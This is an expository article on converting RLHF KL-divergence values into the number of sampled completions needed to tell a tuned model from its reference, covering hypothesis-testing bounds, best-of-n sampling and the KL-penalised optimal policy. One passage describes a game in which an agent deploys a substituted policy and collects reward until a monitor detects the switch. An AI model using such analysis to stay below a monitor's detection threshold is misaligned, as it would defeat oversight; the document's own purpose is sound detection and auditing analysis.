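# Reported KL values in RLHF and the number of samples needed to tell a tuned model from its reference

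## From a KL value to a number of completions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, usually by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Second, they collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output people would prefer. Third, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

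The reward model only approximates what people want, and training hard against it tends to produce poor answers that score well. Lambert lists nonsensical text, repetition, switches of language, and mathematical working that is easy to follow but reaches a badly wrong result. To limit this, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the reference's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement, and the KL coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight in training. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this penalty.

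A KL value depends on which frozen copy serves as the reference. This is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, and not normally the raw pretrained model. Lambert prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, completes the sentence and then continues with jumbled text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and other tuning, gives the president's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Some of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, and a KL value measured from the supervised model excludes that part.

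Papers report how far a tuned model has drifted from its reference in nats, the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Ten nats is hard to picture, but hypothesis testing, the part of statistics concerned with choosing between rival explanations of data, lets us convert it into the number of sampled answers needed to tell the two models apart. The central theorem is the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) describes as the source of KL divergence's operational interpretation. The conversion takes one line, but its limits need more explanation and matter more for interpreting a published KL value.

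### The KL value as an average

Let x be a prompt and y a completion, meaning one full sampled answer to that prompt. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the tuned model gives to the completion and q(y|x) for the probability under the reference. The log-likelihood ratio of the completion is

ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x).

A value of 3 means that the completion is about 20 times as probable under the tuned model, since e³ is about 20. A negative value means that the reference gives it the higher probability. The KL value D is the mean of this ratio when the completions come from the tuned model:

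D = average over prompts x, and over completions y sampled from the tuned model, of [ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x)].

This is the same quantity that training penalizes. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as expected reward minus β times the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses, averaged over prompts.

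Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the preceding text. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the log-likelihood ratio of a completion is the sum of the log-probability differences at its tokens, and D is the expected value of that sum. To compute the ratio, the sample code in Lambert generates an answer from the model in training, looks up the log-probability of each generated token under both models, adds up each set and subtracts one total from the other. If answers are 200 tokens long and the two models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, D is 10 nats. Some training logs show the per-token figure and others show the total, and confusing them makes the result wrong by a factor of the answer's length in tokens.

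Suppose an observer sees both prompts and completions, and the prompts come from the same source whichever model is answering. The probability of the prompt then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels. This leaves the ratio for the completion given the prompt, and averaging its logarithm over completions and prompts gives D. This average can hide large differences between prompts, which will cause problems later.

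KL divergence can differ enormously depending on which distribution comes first. D(tuned‖reference) averages over what the tuned model writes, so it is large when the tuned model often produces text that is very improbable under the reference. D(reference‖tuned) averages over what the reference writes, so it is large when tuning has made the reference's ordinary output improbable. RLHF papers report D(tuned‖reference) because training already samples from the tuned model and the log-probabilities are available. Lambert, like many people in machine learning, calls this the "reverse KL" because the model in training comes first. Here, however, "reverse KL" means D(reference‖tuned), and "the KL value", or D, always means D(tuned‖reference).

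### Naming the source of a batch

An observer sees m completions, all from the tuned model or all from the reference, each for a new prompt drawn at random. The observer can compute the probability of any completion under both models and must decide which model produced them. The false-alarm rate is the probability of choosing the tuned model when the completions came from the reference, and the miss rate is the probability of the reverse error.

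The observer's best procedure is to add up the log-likelihood ratios of the m completions and answer "tuned" if the total exceeds a threshold. Neyman and Pearson showed in the 1930s that no other rule has a lower miss rate at the same false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. As Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) explain in *Information Theory*, the total divided by m settles near D as m grows if the tuned model is the source, and near minus the reverse KL if the reference is the source. Any fixed threshold for this average strictly between those two values drives both error rates to zero as m grows.

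The Chernoff–Stein lemma answers it for an observer who holds the miss rate at some fixed level. In the form that Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, give it, the best achievable false-alarm rate satisfies

ln(false-alarm rate) = −mD + o(m),

where o(m) stands for terms that become negligible next to m. In rough terms the false-alarm rate falls as exp(−mD). The level at which the observer fixed the miss rate drops out of the leading term altogether.

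To prove this, let L be the total log-likelihood ratio of a batch, so that the batch's probability under the reference is exp(−L) times its probability under the tuned model. Suppose the observer answers "tuned" whenever L exceeds m(D − δ), for a small margin δ. As m grows, L/m settles near D under the tuned model, so misses become rare. A false alarm occurs when a batch from the reference has L above m(D − δ). Together, all batches with L that high have a reference probability of at most exp(−m(D − δ)) times their probability under the tuned model. Since the latter probability is at most 1, the false-alarm rate is at most exp(−m(D − δ)).

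No other rule improves on this rate. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, the tuned model gives a total probability of at least 95 per cent to the batches that the observer labels "tuned". For large m, nearly all of that probability is on batches with L below m(D + δ), and the reference gives each of those batches at least exp(−m(D + δ)) times the probability that the tuned model gives it. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the upper and lower bounds on the rate are equal.

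So the direction of KL that RLHF papers report governs how fast the false-alarm rate can fall when the miss rate is fixed. If the false-alarm rate is fixed instead, the best miss rate falls as exp(−m × reverse KL). TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* lists the belief that the two exponents are equal as a common mistake. An auditor mainly worried about missing a modified model would want the reverse KL, which papers rarely report. If both error rates have to shrink together, the relevant exponent is the Chernoff information, which is never larger than either KL divergence.

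(The lemma often goes by the shorter name of Stein's lemma. Statisticians use that name too for a result about the covariance of jointly normal variables, which has nothing to do with sample counts.)

### How far to trust the exponent

The lemma describes the limit of many completions, but at the values of D that interest us, we may need only three completions, or even one. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) points out that asymptotic results give no concrete guarantee for finite samples and cannot settle how many samples a given accuracy requires.

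Lungu and Kontoyiannis show how far naive use of the formula can underestimate the false-alarm rate. They consider 50 tosses of a coin that has either a 60 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of heads. The KL divergence is about 0.27 nats per toss, so exp(−mD) is roughly one in a million. The lowest achievable false-alarm rate is actually about one in a thousand at a miss rate of about 1.6 per cent, and nearly one in ten at a miss rate of 0.006 per cent.

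The picture is kinder when the question is about counts instead of probabilities. To reach a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the formula exp(−mD) would ask for about 25 tosses, and the true requirement at the 1.6 per cent miss rate is about 50. An error of three orders of magnitude in the probability is a factor of two in the sample. That is tolerable for coins, whose log-likelihood ratio takes only two modest values. Whether it is tolerable for language models depends on the spread of the ratio. The standard refinement, due to Strassen, makes this explicit:

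ln(false-alarm rate) ≈ −mD − √m σ Φ⁻¹(miss rate) − ½ ln m.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio under the tuned model, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, about −1.64 for a miss rate of 5 per cent. This makes the middle term positive, which makes the observer's task harder. The middle term is as large as the leading term when m is about (1.64 σ/D)², so the plain exponent is a poor guide until m is well above that value. If σ is a third of D, the value is below one completion. If σ is three times D, it is about 24 completions. Lungu and Kontoyiannis also show that the formula becomes unreliable when the permitted miss rate is tiny, with some of its estimated probabilities above 1.

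### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A real monitor would seldom fix m in advance. Completions arrive one after another, and the monitor can stop at any point. Statisticians call this sequential testing. The requirement on false alarms becomes stricter, since the probability of ever raising the alarm while the reference is the source, however long the monitoring runs, must stay below the chosen rate. In return the monitor gets to stop early on easy cases. Harris and colleagues state the classical bound for tests that are certain to detect the tuned model in the end:

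expected number of completions before detection ≥ ln(1/false-alarm rate)/D.

The numerator is ln 20, or 3.00, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 4.61 at 1 per cent. The expectation is over completions from the tuned model, and KL is again in the direction that papers report.

A simple rule comes close to the bound. The monitor keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios and raises the alarm when it reaches 1/(false-alarm rate), which is 20 for a rate of 5 per cent. If the completions come from the reference, the expected value of the product stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. If they come from the tuned model, the logarithm of the product rises by D per completion on average and reaches ln 20 after about 3/D completions. This rule attains the bound to leading order as the false-alarm rate tends to zero. At ordinary rates the product overshoots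 the threshold, possibly by a lot, because it moves in jumps.

Harris and colleagues use this result to define a game. An agent deploys some policy in place of the reference and collects reward until a monitor detects the switch. The agent's expected total is the expected reward per completion times the expected number of completions before detection, so to leading order it is proportional to the expected reward per completion divided by D. They prove that the best policy is a solution of the ordinary KL-penalised objective at one particular β, and that this β equals the most reward obtainable per nat of divergence. On this reading, the KL penalty penalises a policy for being distinguishable from the reference. The result assumes that the reference itself earns negative expected reward, perhaps after subtracting the cost of training, since otherwise the agent could keep the reference and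 never face detection. It also holds only in the limit of a very small false-alarm rate, where the overshoot becomes negligible.

### A floor that holds for any number of completions

D also gives a bound that holds for any finite number of completions m. Any procedure the observer uses turns the batch of m completions into a single answer, "tuned" or "reference". By the data-processing inequality, no processing of data can increase the KL divergence between its two possible sources, so the divergence between the two distributions of the answer is at most the divergence between the two distributions of the batch. The batch divergence is mD because the completions are independent. Polyanskiy and Wu use the same step in their treatment of rare events.

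Write a for the false-alarm rate and b for the miss rate. The answer is "tuned" with probability 1 − b under the tuned model and a under the reference, so the inequality reads

(1 − b) ln((1 − b)/a) + b ln(b/(1 − a)) ≤ mD.

The left side is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65, when both error rates are 5 per cent, and 0.98 × ln 99, or 4.50, when both are 1 per cent. Dividing by D gives a lower bound on m. The sequential bound follows from the same inequality, with the expected stopping time in place of m. A test that always eventually detects the tuned model has b = 0, so the left side becomes ln(1/a).

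The table rounds the floors up to whole completions. Its fourth column is for an observer who accepts a 5 per cent miss rate but wants a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which makes the left side 12.9. The last column gives the sequential bound on the mean, with a minimum of one because the monitor must see at least one completion.

| D (nats) | Both errors 5% | Both errors 1% | Miss 5%, false alarm one in a million | Sequential mean, false alarm 5% |
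|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 46 | 130 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The derivation doesn't assume that the observer can compute the two models' probabilities, so these floors apply to a trained classifier or a human reader as well as to a likelihood-ratio test. Most people outside a laboratory cannot compute the probabilities and will need more completions. Confusing per-token KL with whole-completion KL gives the wrong floor. If a model's KL is 0.05 nats per token and its answers are 200 tokens long, D is 10 nats and the floor is 1 completion, but using 0.05 as D gives a floor of 53.

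Choosing the prompts can loosen the bound. An observer who does so should replace D with its average over those prompts, which could be much larger if they are well chosen.

Some tuned models come very close to the floor. Suppose a tuned model outputs only completions from a certain set, in the same relative proportions as the reference, and the reference lands in that set 5 per cent of the time. Every completion the tuned model writes then has a log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, so D is 3.00. The observer needs only one completion. An observer who answers "tuned" whenever it falls in the set never misses the tuned model and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the reference's completions. If the set is small enough that the reference lands in it with probability exp(−10), D is 10 and the false-alarm rate from one completion is about 1 in 22,000. When the log-likelihood ratio is the same for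 every completion the tuned model writes, D nearly determines how well an observer can tell the two models apart.

### Why D sets no ceiling

Tuning can also change some completions much more than others. A tuned model might behave like its reference nine times out of ten and otherwise write something almost impossible under the reference, with a log-likelihood ratio of about 100 nats. That ratio is less unusual than it sounds, since a 200-token answer reaches it at an average of half a nat per token. The ordinary completions have 0.9 times their probability under the reference, so each has a ratio of ln 0.9, or about −0.1. D is then 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.1, or about 10 nats.

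The lower bound for 10 nats is one completion, but the observer needs 29 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one changed completion. The chance that a batch of m contains none is 0.9 to the power m, which is 5.2 per cent at 28 completions and 4.7 per cent at 29. The observer can reduce the number to 28, but no further, by using the whole 5 per cent false-alarm allowance to guess at random that the model is tuned when no changed completion appears. One changed completion is enough to identify the tuned model, because the reference would produce one in a batch of 29 with probability of about 1 in 10⁴³. Nearly all of the 10 nats comes from how strongly this rare observation favours the tuned model, and a twentieth of that evidence would be enough.

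In the same construction, if 1 per cent of completions change and each of those has a log-probability ratio of 1,000 nats, D is still about 10 but the observer needs 299 completions. Making the changed completions rarer and their log ratios proportionally larger keeps D near 10 while the number needed grows without limit, so D alone cannot give an upper bound on that number.

The sequential bound goes wrong here in the same way. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it allows detection after an average of 0.3 completions, but the first changed completion takes an average of 10 to appear. The leading-order formula becomes accurate only when the false-alarm rate is so low that detection requires several changed completions. At a rate of exp(−1,000), which nobody uses in practice, ln(1/false-alarm rate) is 1,000 and the monitor needs about ten changed completions. That takes about 100 completions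 in total, which matches the formula's 1,000/10 = 100.

In this example, reporting the reverse KL as well as the forward KL would have warned readers how many completions the test needs. The reference almost always writes ordinary completions, and the tuned model gives each of them 0.9 times its reference probability, so the reverse KL is about 0.105 nats. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* derives floors in both directions from the data-processing inequality, using arguments that differ only in the order of the two distributions. With the reverse KL in place of D, the floor at 5 per cent errors is 2.65/0.105, or 26 completions, and the true requirement is 28.

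That fix fails when the change is confined to certain prompts. If the tuned model matches the reference on 90 per cent of prompts and differs from it by 100 nats in both directions on the other 10 per cent, then D and the reverse KL are both 10 nats and both floors are 1. The observer still needs 29 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting an affected one. If the observer tosses a coin when no affected prompt appears, 22 prompts are enough to bring both error rates just under 5 per cent. An observer who knows which prompts to try needs only one completion. The arithmetic is the same in both examples, but choosing prompts helps only when the change is tied to a topic, not when it affects one answer in ten on every prompt.

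Pensia and colleagues show that when the two error rates are equal, the required number of samples is proportional to ln(1/error rate) divided by the Hellinger divergence, up to constant factors and provided that the two distributions are not already very far apart. The Hellinger divergence is 1 minus the sum, over all possible outcomes, of √(p × q). It lies between 0 and 1, so a completion that happens a tenth of the time can add only a limited amount to it, however improbable the completion is under the reference. A KL divergence has no such limit. In the model that changes one completion in ten, the Hellinger divergence is about 0.05 whether the changed completions carry 100 nats or 1,000. The Hellinger divergence is never more than half of D, so D gives a lower bound on the number of samples. D gives no upper bound, because the Hellinger divergence can be small even when D is large.

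Their analysis also covers unequal errors, and one of their examples is almost the case above. It compares a coin that never lands heads with one that rarely does. A single head is conclusive, so a very low false-alarm rate requires no extra samples, but a very low miss rate increases the number needed by a logarithmic factor. For the model that changes one completion in ten, 29 completions give a miss rate of about 5 per cent, whether the accepted false-alarm rate is 5 per cent or one in a million. Cutting the miss rate to one in a million takes 132. The exponent for large samples does not reflect this asymmetry, because it does not depend on the prior odds of the two hypotheses or on which of them is which.

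Constant factors matter when the answer may be 5 or 50. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives explicit upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed, and they differ by only a factor of four. For equal prior odds and an average error of 1 per cent, the bounds for the model that changes one completion in ten are 19 and 75 completions, and direct calculation gives 38. The bounds depend on the sum of √(p × q) for the two models, which cannot be calculated from D.

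An easier repair for anyone running the training is to log σ, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratios that go into D, alongside D itself. Together, D and σ do set a ceiling on the number of completions needed. Suppose the observer answers "tuned" when the total ratio reaches ln 20, which keeps false alarms at or below 5 per cent by the argument in the lemma's proof. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, then limits the chance that the total falls short. For D = 10 and σ = 3, three completions are guaranteed to be enough for a 5 per cent miss rate. For D = 10 and σ = 30, roughly the spread in the example with 100-nat completions, the guarantee needs 172, a crude but finite bound on the true figure of 28.

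## Best-of-n sampling and the ideal KL-penalised policy: two cases that can be computed exactly

An observer who knows the full distribution of the log-likelihood ratio can calculate exactly how many completions are needed to tell a tuned model from its reference, without relying on lower and upper bounds. This calculation is possible for two idealised ways of tuning a model. The first is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The reference model generates n completions for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The second is the policy (the rule for producing completions) that reinforcement learning would reach if it perfectly maximised reward minus the KL penalty.

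### The KL value of best-of-n

Developers use best-of-n in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions. Choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than tuning the model by reinforcement learning, and even choosing the best of 4 significantly increased human preference for its answers.

Take one prompt and label each completion with its reward percentile u, the fraction of the reference's completions for that prompt that score no higher. Suppose for now that scores never tie and that no single completion has a noticeable probability. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for completions from the reference. The best of n completions has a percentile below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

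n·u^(n−1).

The uniform density is 1, and selection depends on nothing but the score, so the log-likelihood ratio of a completion at percentile u is

ln n + (n − 1) ln u.

To average this, note that under best-of-n the quantity −ln u exceeds t with probability exp(−nt), which makes it an exponential variable with mean 1/n. Therefore

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Under the reference, −ln u is exponential with mean 1, so the reverse KL is n − 1 − ln n. Mroueh (2024) derives both expressions using the same exponential variables in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

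At large n, D is almost one nat less than ln n. It would equal ln n if best-of-n sampling drew only from the top 1/n of the distribution, but the chosen sample falls outside the top 1/n more than a third of the time. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, and D reaches 10 nats at an n of about 60,000, the largest that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

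The table compares the general lower bound on the number of completions, computed from D, with the exact number the best test needs. The best test sums −ln u over the completions in a batch. This sum has a gamma distribution under either source, with a scale n times smaller under best-of-n, so the exact number follows from standard gamma quantiles.

| n | D (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Floor, both errors 5% | Needed, both errors 5% | Floor, both errors 1% | Needed, both errors 1% |
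|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 46 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The floor here is at least half the number of completions needed, and it is exact from n = 64 upwards. One completion is enough at 5 per cent error rates once n reaches 59, where D is 3.09.

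### Where the formula is only an upper bound

A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many completions, and each takes up an interval of percentiles as wide as its probability. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-n produces that completion with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The density n·u^(n−1) varies inside the interval, but the observer sees one completion with one ratio, so some of the divergence is lost. The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n is therefore an upper bound on D, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Several earlier papers had assumed it was the exact value.

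They also showed that the formula exceeds D by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent completions from the reference are identical. For n = 64 the multiplier is 8,064, so the excess stays below 0.01 nats if fewer than about one pair in 800,000 matches. Answers several paragraphs long, sampled at an ordinary temperature, should match far less often than that.

Short answers can fail it badly. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the reward model prefers. However large n becomes, D cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing. They found the same problem in Google's Gemma 9B IT on prompts with little room for variation, such as a request for the capital of France, where the formula was already loose at n of about 20. (They picked the prompts by hand, and the reward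 in that test was the reference's own log-probability, so the example shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.)

Suppose the reference gives the preferred answer 90 per cent of the time. Best-of-64 gives it almost always, so D is −ln 0.9, about 0.105 nats. The observer has to see the preferred answer 29 times in a row before the reference's chance of such a run drops below 5 per cent. Using the formula's value for D instead gives a floor of one completion. That floor is still valid, since an overestimate of D can only lower it, but it is useless as an estimate of how many completions the observer needs.

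Beirami and colleagues propose a correction based on ε, the probability that the reference gives to the selected completion. Their estimate agrees with the formula when nε is small and levels off near ln(1/ε) when nε is large. They conjecture, without proof, that its average never falls below D, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this.

Mroueh extends the upper bound to infinite sets of completions and to reward models that give different completions the same score. Equality holds only if every completion has a different reward and the reward's distribution under the reference is continuous and strictly increasing. OpenAI's post likewise assumes that the distribution has no point masses. The formula covers only one round of selection from a fixed reference, whereas Llama 2-Chat went through several.

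### One completion from best-of-64

The likelihood ratio rises with u, so the best test of a single completion is to answer "tuned" when its percentile is above a cutoff c. The miss rate is c⁶⁴ and the false-alarm rate is 1 − c.

If the observer allows a miss rate of 5 per cent, c is 0.954 and the false-alarm rate is 4.6 per cent. The Chernoff–Stein exponent gives exp(−3.17), or 4.2 per cent, which is close even though the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many completions. If the observer instead fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, c is 0.95 and the miss rate is 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.8 per cent. The relevant exponent is then the reverse KL, which gives exp(−58.8), or about 3 in 10²⁶, too small by 24 orders of magnitude.

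The difference comes from the spread of the log-likelihood ratio. Under best-of-64, this ratio is 4.16 minus 0.98 times an exponential variable with mean 1. It can never exceed 4.16, and its standard deviation is 0.98, less than a third of D. A single draw is therefore usually near the average, and the exponent depends only on the average. A procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat draws completions from the reference until one scores above a threshold. Every completion it returns has the same ratio, as in the earlier example of a model confined to a fixed set of completions, so one completion yields a false-alarm rate of exactly exp(−D). Best-of-64 is close to this case, but its ratio varies slightly between completions.

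Under the reference, the ratio is 4.16 minus 63 times an exponential variable with mean 1. Its standard deviation is 63, larger than the reverse KL. The average is −58.8 mostly because of mediocre and poor completions, which best-of-64 would almost never select. A completion of median score has a ratio of −39.5, and one in the bottom 1 per cent has a ratio below −286. These very low ratios don't help an observer who has one completion and must keep false alarms at 5 per cent. The observer has to set the cutoff at a ratio of 0.93, where the reference's top 5 per cent begins, and best-of-64 falls below that 3.8 per cent of the time.

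With more completions, the average log-ratio of a reference batch moves down towards −58.8, and the threshold can be lowered with it. With two completions and the same false-alarm rate, the miss rate is about 3 in a billion. The exponent would put it near 10⁻⁵¹, and even at ten completions the miss rate has fallen by only about 31 nats per completion, a little over half of the reverse KL. The gap between 3 in a billion and 10⁻⁵¹ makes no difference to an auditor, who needs to know that two completions are enough and one is not. Neither KL direction gives that information by itself.

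### The exponential tilt

Write r(x, y) for the reward of completion y to prompt x. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the exponential tilt,

p*(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's completions and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π,

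expected reward − β·KL(π‖q) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖p*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for a finite set of completions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

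*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann and Gibbs distributions of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and says that research on fine-tuning mostly rediscovered it. Notation differs between papers. Mroueh and *How to post-train on a surrogate*, for example, write β for the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

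Now suppose that, for a given prompt, the rewards of the reference's completions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + s²/β. The normalising constant satisfies ln Z = μ/β + s²/(2β²), and the log-likelihood ratio of a completion is r/β − ln Z. Its mean under the tilt is

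D = (μ + s²/β)/β − μ/β − s²/(2β²) = s²/(2β²).

The log ratio has mean −s²/(2β²) under the reference, so the reverse KL also equals D, whereas the two KL directions differ for best-of-n. Since the log ratio is a constant plus r/β, its variance is s²/β², or 2D, under both models. In this case the KL value determines the log ratio's entire distribution, which is normal with variance 2D and mean D under the tuned model or −D under the reference.

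The tilt raises the average reward by s²/β, or s√(2D). Mroueh shows that no policy at the same KL value can gain more if the reference's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. At 3.17 nats the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and best-of-64 on normal rewards gains about 2.3.

### How many completions the tilt needs

Over m completions, the total log-likelihood ratio is normal with variance 2mD and a mean of mD if the source is the tilt or −mD if it is the reference. The two means are 2mD apart, which is √(2mD) standard deviations. To hold both error rates at 5 per cent, the observer needs a threshold 1.645 standard deviations from each mean, so √(2mD) must be at least 3.29. This gives

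m = 3.29²/(2D) = 5.41/D.

For error rates of 1 per cent the distance is 2.326 standard deviations on each side, and

m = 4.65²/(2D) = 10.82/D.

At D = 0.1 nats, these formulas give 55 completions for 5 per cent errors and 109 for 1 per cent, after rounding up. At D = 1 they give 6 and 11, and at D = 3 they give 2 and 4. A single completion is enough once D reaches 5.41 nats for 5 per cent errors, or 10.82 nats for 1 per cent.

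The general floors were 2.65/D samples at 5 per cent errors and 4.50/D at 1 per cent, so the tilt needs 2.0 times the floor in the first case and 2.4 times in the second. The factor grows towards 4 as the permitted errors shrink, because the Chernoff information between these two normal distributions is D/4.

The tilt and best-of-n can differ in detectability at the same KL value. At 3.17 nats and a 5 per cent miss rate, a test on one completion has a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent for best-of-64 and 19 per cent for the normal tilt. Under the tuned policy, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 0.98 for best-of-64 and 2.52 for the tilt, so a completion from the tilt more often looks like ordinary reference output. To keep both error rates at or below 5 per cent, the test needs one completion for best-of-64 and two for the tilt.

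These results assume that s is the same for every prompt. If s varies, D is the average of s²/(2β²) over prompts. The count of 5.41/D is then roughly right for large batches but not for one or two completions, because with so few, much depends on which prompts are drawn.

### Where the normal assumption fails

The assumption hardly matters for weak tilts. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) derives an expansion for the divergence between two tilts of the same model. When one reward is constant, the expansion reduces to D ≈ s²/(2β²), with an error of third order in 1/β, whatever the shape of the reward distribution. A weak tilt also has a small D, so the observer needs many completions, and their total log-likelihood ratio is then close to normal by the central limit theorem.

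The normal formula can be far off for strong tilts. Best-of-n is an exponential tilt with reward ln u and β = 1/(n − 1), because n·u^(n−1) equals n·exp((n − 1) ln u). Under the reference, this reward has a standard deviation of 1, so the normal formula would put D for best-of-64 at 63²/2, or about 1,985 nats, but the true value is 3.17 nats. The reward cannot exceed zero, so once nearly all of a policy's completions have rewards close to zero, a smaller β can move the policy only a little further.

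Pass/fail rewards, which are common for mathematics and code, behave the same way. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference is right half the time, then s is 0.5 and the normal formula gives 12.5 nats at β = 0.1. But a policy that always answers correctly, and keeps the reference's relative proportions among correct answers, has a KL of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. An observer who relied on the 12.5 figure would expect one completion to be more than enough to tell the two apart, but it takes five correct answers in a row before the reference's chance of matching them falls below 5 per cent.

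Learned reward models give continuous scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) scored answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to questions from a mathematics competition. The bulk of each distribution was skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20 per cent fitted a normal curve well in all nine additional cases the paper examined. This is somewhat reassuring because the top of the distribution matters most for a tilt, but the evidence is limited to one small model and one competition.

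A fit to sampled answers also doesn't cover the high rewards that a strong tilt favours. With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the normal formula gives D = 50 and an average reward ten standard deviations above the reference's. A normal reference would reach that reward about once in 10²³ completions, so nobody can check by sampling whether text with such a score exists. If the upper tail instead fell off more slowly than an exponential, Z would depend on a handful of completions with extremely high rewards that no sample is likely to contain.

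Rewards may also follow a mixture of distributions, with one for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but the rewards of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. The tilt multiplies the weight of a normal group by exp(mean/β + variance/(2β²)), so the variance term dominates when β is small. Suppose correct and incorrect answers start out equally common, the correct ones score one unit higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for the correct and 1.2 for the incorrect. After tilting, correct answers are about 2 times as common as incorrect ones at β = 1, but incorrect answers are about 22 times as common as correct ones at β = 0.15. With such a mixture, the log-likelihood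 ratio no longer has a single normal distribution under each model, so the counts of 5.41/D and 10.82/D become approximations of unknown quality.

Working with samples directly avoids the normal assumption. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 completions from the reference for each prompt, weights each in proportion to exp(r/β), and computes the KL value exactly on that pool. The same weights would give the spread of the ratio. But a pool of 8,192 equally likely completions cannot show a divergence above ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one completion. The method therefore works well for moderate tilts but misses the larger divergences, where the normal formula is most doubtful.

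### What the observer has to know

To test for best-of-n, the observer needs the reward model and the reference's distribution of rewards for each prompt, but does not need n or token probabilities from either model. The cutoff for a single completion depends only on the false-alarm rate, and the best statistic for a batch is the sum of ln u, regardless of n.

Finding the percentiles does take sampling, and the counts above leave that out because m covers only completions from the unknown source. Suppose the observer draws 19 completions from the reference for the same prompt and answers "tuned" if the suspect completion outscores them all. The false-alarm rate is exactly 1 in 20. If the source is best-of-64, the suspect is the best of 64 draws, competing with 19 others, so it comes out on top with probability 64/83 and the miss rate is 23 per cent. Exact percentiles would bring that down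 to 3.8 per cent, and approaching this takes hundreds or thousands of reference completions per prompt. (With a single rival, the same counting argument gives 64/65, which is the upper limit that Beirami and colleagues prove for the rate at which best-of-64 beats the reference.)

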